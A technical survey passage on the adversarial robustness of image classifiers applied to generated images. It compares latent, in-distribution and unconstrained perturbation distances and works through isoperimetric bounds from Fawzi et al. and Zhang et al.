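# Robustness of classifiers composed with generative models: latent, in-distribution and unconstrained adversarial perturbations

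## Three ways to measure how easily a classifier's decision changes

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". Its robustness at a given image is the size of the smallest change that makes it return a different label. This definition does not specify which changes are allowed or where to measure their size. Suppose the images come from a generator g, usually a trained neural network, that turns a vector of random numbers z into an image g(z). One can then change z and measure how far it moved, change the image only into another image that g can produce, or change the image in any way. These distances often differ for the same classifier and image, by a factor above twenty in some measurements on generated images, and papers do not always state clearly which one they report.

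### Adversarial perturbations and the search for them

Interest in small changes began more than a decade ago, when researchers found that a neural network may mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly after a pattern too faint for a person to notice is added. The pattern is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual test. For an image x with correct class c, an attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ such that the network's top class for x + δ is not c and the norm (length) of δ is within a budget ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the most common budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 steps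 on a scale from 0 to 255. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. Salvatore and colleagues judge that, after ten years of work on defences, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

Budget and distance describe the same property. An image's distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. The success rate of a perfect attack at budget ε would therefore equal the share of images whose distance is at most ε.

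Real attacks are not perfect, because nobody can check every point within the budget. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their method. It uses the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's output fits the correct label y less well. At each step the attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back to the nearest image within the budget:

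x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights and Π is the projection back into the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. This isn't proof, and they acknowledge that isolated perturbations with much higher loss may exist. A successful search therefore gives an upper bound on the true distance, but a failed search doesn't rule out an adversarial perturbation within the budget.

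The same search supplies a defence. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ to minimise the average over the data of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, one attacks the current network on each batch of training images, then updates the weights on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and it was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks.

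### Generators and latent vectors

A generator takes a latent vector z as input, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. Three families of generator matter here. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder to compress an image into a latent vector and a decoder to rebuild the image from that vector. After training, the decoder serves as the generator. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model as learning to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise. *Generative Models* (2026) contrasts the single decoding step of a VAE with the many random steps of a diffusion model. The starting noise therefore determines a diffusion model's image only if the sampler adds no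 further randomness or the later random draws are held fixed.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a generator g that maps a latent vector z with d coordinates to an image with m coordinates. The vector z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so its coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Applying the classifier f to the generator's output gives a composed map, f(g(z)), that labels latent vectors directly. This map has its own decision boundaries in latent space, and a boundary that is flat there can be strongly curved in image space, or the reverse.

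The set of all images g can produce is its range. In their experiments d is 100, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the range has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. It serves as a model of the data manifold, the low-dimensional set on or near which real images are assumed to lie. Salvatore and colleagues gave this assumption some support by estimating that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 degrees of freedom, though their method gives too low a number unless the sample is enormous.

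### The three distances

For an image x = g(z), the definitions of Fawzi and colleagues are as follows.

Latent robustness: r_Z = min ‖r‖₂ over latent vectors r with f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(g(z))

In-distribution robustness: r_in = min ‖g(z + r) − x‖ over latent vectors r with f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(x)

Unconstrained robustness: r_unc = min ‖r‖ over image changes r with f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

The middle line measures the distance between x and the image that the latent vector r leads to. The length of r itself doesn't matter, so r can be very large as long as that image is close to x. The distance in image space can use any norm, while length in latent space is always Euclidean.

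The inequality r_unc ≤ r_in always holds because r_unc is a minimum over a larger set of changes. Both measure the smallest image-space change that alters the label, but r_in allows only changes of the form g(z + r) − x, which keep the image in the range of g, while r_unc also allows changes that take it out of that range.

No such ordering connects r_Z with the other two, because it is a distance between latent vectors, not between images. Fawzi and colleagues relate the two kinds of distance by assuming that two latent vectors at distance t always give images at most ω(t) apart, for some increasing function ω. In the simplest case ω(t) = L·t, where L (no longer the loss) is the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which g stretches a latent distance into an image distance. Moving z by the shortest step that flips the label gives an image that lies in the range of g, has a different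 label, and is at most ω(r_Z) from the original. So r_in ≤ ω(r_Z), or r_in ≤ L·r_Z in the Lipschitz case.

The converse is false. A generator could map its latent line to a horseshoe in image space whose two tips almost touch. Images at the two tips are then close together, but their latent vectors are at opposite ends of the line. If f labels the tips differently, r_in is tiny there, but r_Z may still be large.

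A search returns only an upper bound on each distance, so the ratio of two measured distances can be higher or lower than the true ratio. If attacks through a generator are harder to carry out well than attacks on pixels, the measurements will overestimate r_in more than r_unc, and the gap will look wider than it is.

### A worked example

Take images with just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a latent space of one dimension. Let

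g(z) = (2z, 0), f(x) = sign(x₁ + 10·x₂), z = 1.

The image is (2, 0), with score 2 and label "+".

In latent space, f(g(z)) = sign(2z), which changes when z passes 0, so r_Z = 1. (Strictly, the label changes just beyond the boundary, so the minimum is a limit.) The corresponding image, (0, 0), is the nearest point of the range where the label changes, so r_in = 2. This equals L·r_Z with L = 2, as expected when the generator stretches all distances by the same factor.

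The unconstrained distance is the distance from (2, 0) to the line x₁ + 10·x₂ = 0, which is 2/√(1² + 10²) = 2/√101 ≈ 0.20. The nearest point on the line is about (1.98, −0.20), so almost all of the movement is in the second pixel. The in-distribution distance is about ten times as large.

The second pixel is 0 in every image that g produces, so the classifier's weight of 10 on it matters only when a perturbation changes that pixel. If the weight is k instead of 10, r_Z stays at 1 and r_in at 2, while r_unc becomes 2/√(1 + k²), which is 2 when k = 0 and about 0.02 when k = 100. The classifiers agree on every image g produces, whatever the value of k, so testing on images drawn from g cannot distinguish them.

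Rescaling the latent space changes r_Z but not r_in or r_unc. For example, with g(z) = (20z, 0) and z = 0.1, the image is still (2, 0), but r_Z drops from 1 to 0.1. A latent distance is therefore meaningful only relative to a particular generator.

The mechanism was known before these measures were defined. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) proved that tilting a linear classifier's boundary along a direction in which the data have zero variance can bring it arbitrarily close to the data without changing the class of any data point. Real images vary a little in most directions, so tilting can change the class of some points, but only a few when the variance is small. In one of their calculations, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle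 changes the class of only 0.2% of the points.

The tilt is geometrically possible but not inevitable. In experiments with linear support vector machines, Tanay and Griffin found that weak regularisation (a light penalty on large weights) produced strong tilting and that heavy regularisation suppressed it. For deep networks, the tilt has to be measured. Fawzi and colleagues measured the gap on GAN images and proved that replacing an input with the closest image the generator can produce closes most of it.

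### Changed predictions and errors

All three formulas measure whether the classifier's label changed, not whether the new label is wrong. Fawzi and colleagues point out that this is convenient, because one can measure robustness on any number of generated images without knowing their true classes. But a large enough change to a picture of a 5 will turn it into a picture of a 6, in which case the new label "6" is correct.

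Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, classified the definitions of an adversarial image in use. Here c(x) is the true label of x, and x′ is the perturbed image. Under the prediction-change convention, x′ is adversarial when f(x′) ≠ f(x). Under the error-region convention, it is adversarial only when f(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning that the classifier mislabels the perturbed image. Much of the literature on attacks uses a compromise, f(x′) ≠ c(x), which compares the new prediction with the true label of the original. If f labelled the original correctly, the compromise gives the same distance as prediction change.

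Whether we count changed predictions or errors matters even for a perfect classifier. Suppose that, for the same two-pixel images, the true label is sign(x₁) everywhere and f is also sign(x₁). At z = 0.01 the image is (0.02, 0), close to the true class boundary. Counting changed predictions gives r_Z = 0.01 and r_in = r_unc = 0.02, which makes f look extremely fragile. But f makes no errors, so if we count only errors, there are no adversarial examples at any distance and the robustness is infinite. Any classifier that gets the boundary right will look fragile near it if we count changed predictions.

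Consider the tilted classifier, sign(x₁ + 10·x₂), again with true label sign(x₁). At z = 1, the unconstrained distance barely depends on whether one counts changed predictions or errors, because just across the tilted line the true label is still "+" and the changed prediction is an error. The in-distribution distance is 2 if one counts changed predictions but infinite if one counts errors, since this classifier is right about every image in the range. The gap between r_in and r_unc is therefore a factor of ten or unbounded, depending on the convention, which is not a property of the classifier.

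Measuring robustness by changed predictions can overestimate how much an input must change before the classifier makes an error. Diochnos and colleagues studied classifiers on strings of random bits, where the label is "true" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires 5 bits, and the learned rule requires those 5 and 95 others. By the paper's formulas, changing the learned rule's prediction takes about 50 flipped bits on average. Reaching an error takes at most 6, because a few flips make the correct label "true" while the learned rule still outputs "false".

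The error-region convention is the better definition, but it is harder to use. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets it aside as typically not measurable, because perturbed images have no labels. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) uses a stricter variant, calling an attack consistent if it flips the prediction but leaves the score behind the true label unchanged. In the two-pixel example, such an attack can change only x₂, and by the paper's condition the smallest one has size 2/10 = 0.20, compared with 0.199 without the restriction. Under the same condition, the perfect classifier has none. Keeping the score fixed is stricter than keeping the label, so the error rate under consistent attacks is a lower bound on the error rate under label-preserving attacks, and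 ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

### Two meanings of "on-manifold"

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) define an on-manifold adversarial example as a misclassified image whose original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. They search for such examples by running PGD in latent space to increase the loss of f(g(z + ζ)), keeping every coordinate of ζ within a budget η. They train a separate generator for each class to keep the true label from changing. Like r_Z, their on-manifold robustness concerns perturbations in latent space, and it counts the errors found within the budget. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) also uses "on-manifold" for changes to a diffusion model's starting noise. The in-distribution robustness of Fawzi and colleagues also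 keeps the perturbed image on the modelled manifold, but it measures distance between images and counts any changed prediction.

Stutz and colleagues defend the latent budget because they think a norm on the manifold captures similarity better than a norm on pixels. Their latent perturbations thicken a stroke or remove a pullover's collar, while pixel attacks add what looks like noise. That is a fair argument for the measure, but it does not make latent distances comparable with pixel distances. Stutz and colleagues set both budgets to 0.3, which is 30% of the pixel range (0 to 1) but only 7.5% of the range to which they confine the latent coordinates of their learned generators (−2 to 2). How much a latent change of that size alters the image depends on the generator. Readers can interpret a figure for "on-manifold robustness" only if they know the space in which distance was measured and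 the counting convention used.

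## Theorems that limit the robustness of every classifier

For any generator with Gaussian inputs, many latent vectors lie close to a vector with a different label, however the classifier divides the generated images among its labels. Fawzi and colleagues used this fact to derive an upper limit on the robustness of any classifier. The limit in latent space requires no further assumption about the generator, but the limit in image space depends on how much the generator stretches distances. Much of the disagreement over what the theorem shows about real images is about this stretching.

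### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Take a set A of latent vectors and let A_t be the set of all vectors within Euclidean distance t of some vector in A. Write ν(A) for the probability that a standard Gaussian vector falls in A, and Φ(a) for the probability that a single standard Gaussian number is below a. Sudakov and Tsirelson, and independently Borell, proved in the 1970s that

if ν(A) = Φ(a), then ν(A_t) ≥ Φ(a + t).

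Among all sets of a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when we expand it by t. For example, the half-space of vectors whose first coordinate is at most a has probability Φ(a). Expanding it by t moves the boundary to a + t, so its new probability is exactly Φ(a + t).

In *Robust in Practice*, Liao, Convy and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to quantum classifiers and gave a one-dimensional example of a set that grows faster. The numbers below 0 have probability one half, and so does the set of numbers that are either below −1 or between 0 and 1. Expanding the first set by 0.5 gives all numbers below 0.5, which have probability 69%. Expanding the second by the same amount closes its gap and gives all numbers below 1.5, which have probability 93%. The second set has more boundary, so more of the remaining probability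 lies close to that set.

The inequality doesn't depend on d, the number of latent coordinates. Whether d is 1 or 10,000, a set with probability one half covers at least 84% of the distribution after an expansion by 1, and at least 97.7% after an expansion by 2. But the typical length of a latent vector grows like √d, from about 10 when d = 100 to about 100 when d = 10,000, so a step of 2 shrinks from a fifth of that length to a fiftieth. High-dimensional latent spaces therefore make classifiers look fragile only when the step is measured relative to the typical length.

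### From latent regions to image distances

Suppose that f has K labels, and let B_i be the set of latent vectors z for which f(g(z)) = i. These K regions partition the latent space, and ν(B_i) is the share of generated images that f labels i. The regions can have any shape because f can be any classifier.

Fix a label i and let A be the set of all latent vectors with some other label. Its probability is 1 − ν(B_i), which we write as Φ(a_i). By the isoperimetric inequality, the expanded set A_t has probability at least Φ(a_i + t). Everything that the expansion adds to A must come from B_i. It consists of the vectors labelled i from which a step of length at most t reaches another label, and their probability is at least Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i). Vectors with different labels are different vectors, so we can add these probabilities over all labels:

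P(r_Z ≤ t) ≥ Σᵢ [ Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i) ]

This bound in latent space uses only the division of a Gaussian distribution into regions. It would be the same even if the generator were discontinuous or stretched distances a thousandfold, because r_Z is a distance in latent space, not image space.

The inequality r_in ≤ ω(r_Z) carries this over to image space: wherever r_Z is at most t, r_in is at most ω(t). Writing η for ω(t), we get Theorem 1 of Fawzi and colleagues:

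P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ Σᵢ [ Φ(a_i + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(a_i) ]

The same bound holds for r_unc, which is never larger than r_in.

When no label covers more than half of the generated images, the theorem has a simpler but weaker form:

P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2)

For a generator with Lipschitz constant L, ω⁻¹(η) is η/L. Setting η = 2L gives 1 − 1.253 · 0.135 ≈ 0.83, so at least 83% of generated images are within 2L of a generated image with a different label. Whether 2L is small depends on the scale of the images. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. The perturbation is then small relative to the image only if L is much smaller than √d. In this sense, their result concerns "smooth" generators with high-dimensional latent spaces.

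The bound depends on L, but not directly on the number of pixels. Liao and colleagues show how much the distribution of inputs matters for classifiers of quantum states, where the dimension of the state space doubles with every added qubit. For n-qubit states drawn uniformly at random from that space, the upper limit on robustness shrinks like 1/2ⁿ, but for states that encode images from a smooth generator, it shrinks only like 1/√n. They see this as somewhat reassuring for quantum classifiers, but acknowledge that actual robustness could be below the upper limit.

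### A misprint in the formula for many classes

Fawzi and colleagues also give a version for K equally common labels, with K at least 5, to show how the bound depends on K. As printed, their equation (4) is

P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) · exp(−η · √(log(K²/(4π log K))))

The η in the last factor should be ω⁻¹(η). The proof applies a lemma in which the same latent distance appears in both exponents, but the printed equation has ω⁻¹(η) in only one of them. The mistake also makes the formula depend on the units of the pixel values. Storing them from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies η by 255 but leaves ω⁻¹(η) unchanged.

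A simple counterexample shows that the printed formula is false. Let g stretch every latent distance by a factor of exactly 100, and let f cut the latent space into ten parallel slabs of equal probability. An image distance of η = 2 then corresponds to a latent distance of 0.02. The printed formula would guarantee that at least 86% of images are within η of a different label, but only about 11% of latent vectors are within 0.02 of one of the nine boundaries. The full form of Theorem 1 guarantees 3.5%, which is consistent with the 11%. Liao and colleagues make the same error when they rederive the theorem for quantum states, so numerical bounds are better computed from the sum over labels.

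### The latent bound in numbers

With ten equally common labels, the vectors that do not have label i have probability 0.9, and a_i = Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.2816. To find a distance within which at least a quarter of latent vectors must meet a different label, we solve

10 · (Φ(1.2816 + t) − 0.9) = 0.25

This requires Φ(1.2816 + t) = 0.925. Since Φ⁻¹(0.925) ≈ 1.4395, t ≈ 0.158. With d = 100, the average length of a latent vector is about 10, so the relative distance is about 0.016. Fawzi and colleagues report this value, as 16 × 10⁻³, as the upper bound for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The calculation uses no information about the images, and the bound is the same for both datasets because both have ten classes and both generators have 100 latent coordinates.

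More labels bring the boundaries closer, because an image has more labels it can change to. For the same quarter of latent vectors, the distance t is about 0.32 with two equally common labels and about 0.08 with a thousand.

The image-space bound needs an estimate of ω, and taking the worst case over all latent vectors would make the bound very weak. Fawzi and colleagues therefore allow a share κ of latent vectors to be exceptions. For example, at a latent distance of 0.363, the theorem guarantees a changed label for half of all latent vectors. If κ is a quarter, we look for the image distance that a latent step of 0.363 exceeds from at most a quarter of starting points. Excluding those starting points leaves at least a quarter of all images with r_in below that distance. To estimate the distance, Fawzi and colleagues sampled 100 latent vectors and used gradient steps to search around each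 for the most distant image. They could repeat the calculation for several latent distances and keep the best result.

This gave bounds of 0.36 for SVHN and 0.10 for CIFAR-10, as fractions of the average length of an image. A perturbation a third as long as the image is large, and a classifier that fails against it would not usually be called fragile. The CIFAR-10 bound does mean that no classifier of these CIFAR-10-like images can keep its labels against every perturbation a tenth as long as the image. But the classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues trained were much less robust in image space than the bounds allow, so the theorem can't explain the much smaller perturbations that fool trained networks. Fawzi and colleagues think the image-space bound is not tight, because it relies on a limit on how far the generator can stretch, which overestimates the stretching in most directions.

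### When the bound is exact

With two labels, a classifier f meets the latent bound exactly if it gives one label when the first latent coordinate is positive and the other when it is negative. A latent point is within distance t of a label change exactly when its first coordinate is between −t and t. This has probability 2Φ(t) − 1, which equals the theorem's bound. If g also stretches all distances by as much as ω allows, the bound on r_in is exact too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the most robust classifiers have flat boundaries in latent space.

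The bound can't be exact for more than two labels, although they state that it is exact whenever the regions are linearly separable in latent space. Equality would require every label's region to be a half-space, and at most two half-spaces fit into a space without overlapping. So the value of 0.158 for ten labels is a valid limit, but the best possible ten-label classifier must fall somewhat short of it.

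Other classifiers can be far less robust than the half-spaces. Fawzi and colleagues describe a checkerboard in latent space, which rounds each coordinate down to a whole number and assigns the label by whether the sum is even or odd. The two labels are equally common, as with the half-spaces, but every latent vector has boundaries near it in all d directions. The share of vectors within distance t of the other label is at least 1 − (1 − t)ᵈ for t up to one half. With d = 100 and t = 0.05, this is over 99%, compared with 4% for the half-spaces. Both classifiers satisfy Theorem 1, which guarantees only the 4% for two equally common labels. Low measured latent robustness may therefore mean that a classifier has split its classes into many scattered regions, and the theorem bounds only the fragility that no classifier could avoid.

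### Imperfect generators and shared perturbations

Theorem 1 concerns images that the generator produces, but real photographs are never exactly in its range. Fawzi and colleagues therefore prove Theorem 4, which applies when the distribution of generated images is only close to the real one. They measure closeness by the 1-Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance we would have to move the generated images to make them follow the real distribution.

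The proof pairs each real image X with a generated image X′ so that the average distance between partners is W. If f gives the partners different labels, then X′ is a perturbation of X that changes the label. If f gives them the same label, we go from X to X′ and then to the nearest generated image with a different label. The average length of the perturbation is therefore at most W plus the average of r_in. This is a bound on r_unc because the perturbation starts at an image that g may be unable to produce.

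For the average of r_in, they add up the latent bound over all distances t. When ω is concave (it never curves upwards), this gives

average r_unc ≤ ω( Σᵢ [ φ(a_i) − a_i · Φ(−a_i) ] ) + W

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. For ten equally common labels the sum is 10 · (0.1755 − 0.1282) ≈ 0.47, so a generator with Lipschitz constant L gives an average of at most 0.47·L + W. For a thousand labels, 0.47 becomes 0.28. Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler expression for many labels, but it is much looser, with 1.57 in place of 0.47 for ten. The term W matters more. A generator that misses much of the variety in real images will have a large W, and the theorem then has little to say about real images, however smooth the generator is.

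Theorem 3 deals with transfer, the common observation that a perturbation made to fool one network often fools another. Suppose two classifiers f and h disagree on at most a share q of generated images, and that each label's share plus q is at most one half. Now expand the set of latent vectors to which neither classifier gives label i. A vector that both label i, and that lies near this set, can be moved to a place where both have changed their minds. So at least

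1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2q

of the images have a single perturbation of length at most η that changes both labels. With a latent distance of 2 and 5% disagreement, this is about 73%. The two new labels need not be the same. The result makes transfer unsurprising at the distances where Theorem 1 has force, but those are much larger than the perturbations that transfer between networks in practice.

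### The limit binds perfect classifiers too

The most serious objection to reading Theorem 1 as a result about vulnerability is that it concerns changes in prediction rather than errors. The proof does not use the true label of an image, so the theorem also holds when f is the true labelling itself.

For the perfect two-pixel classifier, sign(x₁) with g(z) = (2z, 0), the nearest change of label is at distance 2|z|, and the theorem is exact. The label changes within distance η = 0.5 for 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 20%, of images. These images really are close to an image of the other class.

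Theorem 1 is therefore best understood as a result about dividing a smoothly generated set of images into classes. Many images will lie near a boundary however we draw the classes, even if we draw them correctly. Liao and colleagues defend counting changed predictions on the grounds that true labels are hard to define for images that change gradually from one class to another. That is a good reason to measure changed predictions in experiments, but the theorem still doesn't show that those changes are mistakes.

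Fawzi and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to human vision, because people sort images into classes too. They infer that if people change their answer only under large perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space. They note that researchers usually assume people are this robust, and cite work that questions the assumption. They see no contradiction at current latent dimensions of about 100, where the bounds are too large to conflict with what people can do. Limiting the norm of a perturbation does not limit how visible it is, and they leave this as an open problem.

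There is independent reason to doubt that generators of natural images are smooth. Photographs of cats and photographs of lorries are two separate clusters, with few natural images in between. Suppose a generator sends all but a share m of its latent vectors to two equally likely clusters at least a distance D apart. With Lipschitz constant L, a latent step shorter than D/L can't take us from one cluster to the other. But the isoperimetric inequality forces the latent region of the first cluster to grow quickly when we expand it, and it can grow only into the share m before it reaches the second. Working this through gives

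L ≥ D / (2 · Φ⁻¹((1 + m)/2))

If 10% of the generated images lie between the clusters, L is at least about 4D. If 1% do, L is at least about 40D. If none do, L cannot be finite.

*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) proves this in general. The less probability the data have between their clusters, the larger the generator's Lipschitz constant must be, and no Lipschitz map can turn a Gaussian into data made up of disconnected pieces. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (2026) identifies where the generator must stretch strongly, as measured by its Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. Its bounds don't depend on the dimension of the latent space or the pixel space. If the stretching is confined to a small share of latent vectors, it must be more extreme there.

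These results use the same inequality as Theorem 1, and they weaken its application to images. In the example with a hundredth of the images between two clusters, suppose that f separates the clusters and that its two labels are equally common. Theorem 1 then guarantees that half of the images are within 0.67·L of a different label, but L is at least 40D, so the bound is at least 27 times the gap between the clusters, which is too large to be useful. Fawzi and colleagues allow a generator with jumps by not requiring ω(0) = 0. But a jump of size J between nearby latent vectors makes ω(t) at least J for every t above 0, so the theorem gives no information about perturbations shorter than J.

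### Theorems for one generator per class

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) changed both assumptions. It uses a conditional generator, which in effect has a separate map g_i for each class i, and each map starts from its own Gaussian. The classes can then be arbitrarily far apart in image space without any single map having to span the distance between them. The paper also uses the error-region convention, so an image is vulnerable at budget ε only if f mislabels some image within ε of it.

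The isoperimetric argument now starts from the classifier's mistakes. For class i, take the latent vectors whose images f mislabels, and let R_i be their probability, which is the error rate on that class. Expand this set by ε/L_i, where L_i limits how much g_i stretches short steps. From every latent vector in the expanded set, a step of at most ε/L_i reaches an error, and the image moves by at most ε. Zhang and colleagues let the limit on stretching fail for a small share s of latent vectors, and require ε to be at most L_i times the longest latent step for which the limit holds. If p_i is the share of images in class i, their Theorem 4.3 gives

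share of vulnerable images ≥ Σᵢ p_i · Φ( Φ⁻¹(R_i) + ε/L_i ) − s

A perfect classifier has R_i = 0 for every class, so there is nothing to expand, the sum is 0, and the theorem does not limit its robustness. The objection to Theorem 1 therefore no longer applies. If an imperfect classifier's mistakes have some minimum probability in latent space, a certain number of correctly labelled images must lie near them.

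This bound counts only mistakes on generated images. The tilted two-pixel classifier errs only outside the range of its generator, so Theorem 4.3 gives it a lower bound of zero, however steep the tilt. The theorem describes a part of adversarial vulnerability that comes from ordinary errors, and errors outside the generator's range can add any amount of further vulnerability.

Theorem 4.4 turns this into a ceiling on robust accuracy. If f has an error rate of at least α on every class, and L is the largest of the L_i, then

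robust accuracy ≤ 1 + s − Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L )

We can check Zhang and colleagues' example, with α = 5% and ε/L = 1. Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.645, adding 1 gives −0.645, and Φ(−0.645) ≈ 0.26, so robust accuracy is at most about 74%, ignoring s. They round this to 75% and state it for any classifier with at least 5% risk.

That wording is too broad. The figure requires an error rate of 5% on every class. If we know only that the overall error rate is at least 5%, the classifier could make all its mistakes on one class, where they form a single large region with relatively little boundary. For this case Theorem 4.4 has a second formula,

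robust accuracy ≤ 1 + s − minᵢ { p_i · Φ( Φ⁻¹(α/p_i) + ε/L ) }

With ten equal classes, α/p_i is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so the subtracted term is 0.1 · Φ(1) ≈ 0.084 and the ceiling rises from 74% to about 92%.

### Estimates of the Lipschitz constant

The result now depends on L, which Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling. They drew 1,000 latent vectors and 2,000 neighbours within distance 0.5 of each, then recorded the largest ratio of image distance to latent distance around each vector. Their estimate of L was the ratio that only 0.1% of the vectors exceeded.

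For an ordinary GAN trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this gave 27.01. For ACGAN, a conditional GAN trained on the same digits, it gave about 8 to 10 per class. This difference is expected, because two pictures of a 7 differ less than a 7 and a 0, and the ordinary GAN also has to cover the distance between digits. For BigGAN, a conditional generator of photographs, estimates included 10.4 for hartebeests and 14.5 for jeeps.

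Zhang and colleagues report that with L = 27.01 the earlier theorem is vacuous for ε below 3, meaning that its upper bound on robustness is above 100%. This is true of the simplified form with the factor √(π/2), which gives no information until the latent distance reaches 0.67, or ε about 18, but not of Theorem 1 itself. At ε = 3 the latent distance is 3/27.01 ≈ 0.111, and for ten equally common labels the full sum is 10 · (Φ(1.393) − 0.9) ≈ 0.18. The classifier's prediction must therefore change within a distance of 3 for at least 18% of the generated digits, which is a weak but informative limit.

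The ceilings for conditional generators are also high. For generated digits and an error rate of 1.5%, Zhang and colleagues obtain a maximum robust accuracy of 98.2% at ε = 1 and 97.2% at ε = 3. For ten classes of BigGAN photographs and an error rate of 15%, they obtain 83.5% and 80.0%. These numbers match the formula for classifiers that err at the given rate on every class. The formula for the overall error rate can't apply to the photographs, because with ten equally likely classes α/p_i would be 1.5, which is not a probability. The ceilings should be even higher for classifiers whose errors are unevenly spread across classes.

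Classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained to resist attacks stayed far below these ceilings, especially on the photographs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not inevitable for real image distributions, contrary to work such as that of Fawzi and colleagues. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because a ceiling of 80% shows only that this argument doesn't rule out reaching 80%, not that any classifier can. The images were also generated, so a gap between GAN images and photographs would affect their conclusion as much as that of Fawzi and colleagues.

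The ceilings are also unproven, because sampling underestimates L. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) expresses the constant of a smooth map as the largest norm of its Jacobian over the region considered. A finite sample can miss both the latent vector where the map stretches most and the direction of that stretching. Missing the direction causes a severe underestimate in high dimensions. For example, if a linear map on 100 latent coordinates stretches one direction and flattens all others, a random step is nearly perpendicular to the stretched direction. Even with 1,000 vectors and 2,000 neighbours each, the procedure would return a little under half of the true constant. Real generators stretch in many directions, so the shortfall for ACGAN could be smaller, but its size is unknown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives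 an underestimate. The gradient search that Fawzi and colleagues used to estimate ω has a milder form of this problem, since it may stop at a local maximum.

If the true L is larger than the estimate, ε/L is smaller, so fewer images must lie near a mistake and the correct ceiling is higher than the printed one. Correcting the estimate would therefore widen the gap between the ceilings and the robustness of the trained classifiers.

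A rigorous ceiling requires a guaranteed upper bound on L. Computing L exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Jordan and Dimakis compute an upper bound instead. They enclose all the values that each layer can take in a simple geometric shape, pass these shapes forwards and then backwards through the network, and bound the largest Jacobian norm that the final shape allows. The method scales to VAE and GAN generators for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their bound uses the maximum norm for latent steps and the sum of absolute pixel changes for images, so it also holds for Euclidean distances but is looser. Replacing the sampled constant with a guaranteed one would make the ceilings theorems about a particular generator, but would also move them closer to 1 − α, the accuracy that a classifier with error rate α has without any attack.

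## Theorems on the gap between in-distribution and unconstrained robustness

Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on r_in. The bound applies to r_unc only because r_unc is never larger than r_in. An attacker who may leave the generator's range has many more directions to choose from, but Fawzi and colleagues showed that no upper bound on r_unc that holds for every classifier can be lower by more than a factor of two. They modify an arbitrary classifier so that its unconstrained robustness is at least half of its in-distribution robustness.

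### The nearest-image classifier

Given a classifier f and a generator g, we can build a new classifier f̃. For an input x′, f̃ finds the closest image p = g(z*) in the range of g and returns f(p). If x′ is in the range, the closest image is x′ itself, so f̃ and f agree on every generated image. They therefore have the same error rate on generated images and the same r_in. If x′ is outside the range, f̃(x′) does not depend on f(x′).

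Theorem 2 of Fawzi and colleagues is that, for f̃ and every generated image x,

r_unc(x) ≥ ½ · r_in(x)

To prove it, take any input x′ that f̃ labels differently from x, and let p be the generated image closest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, it can't be closer to x′ than p is:

‖x′ − p‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to p is at most the length of the detour through x′:

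‖x − p‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − p‖ ≤ 2 · ‖x − x′‖

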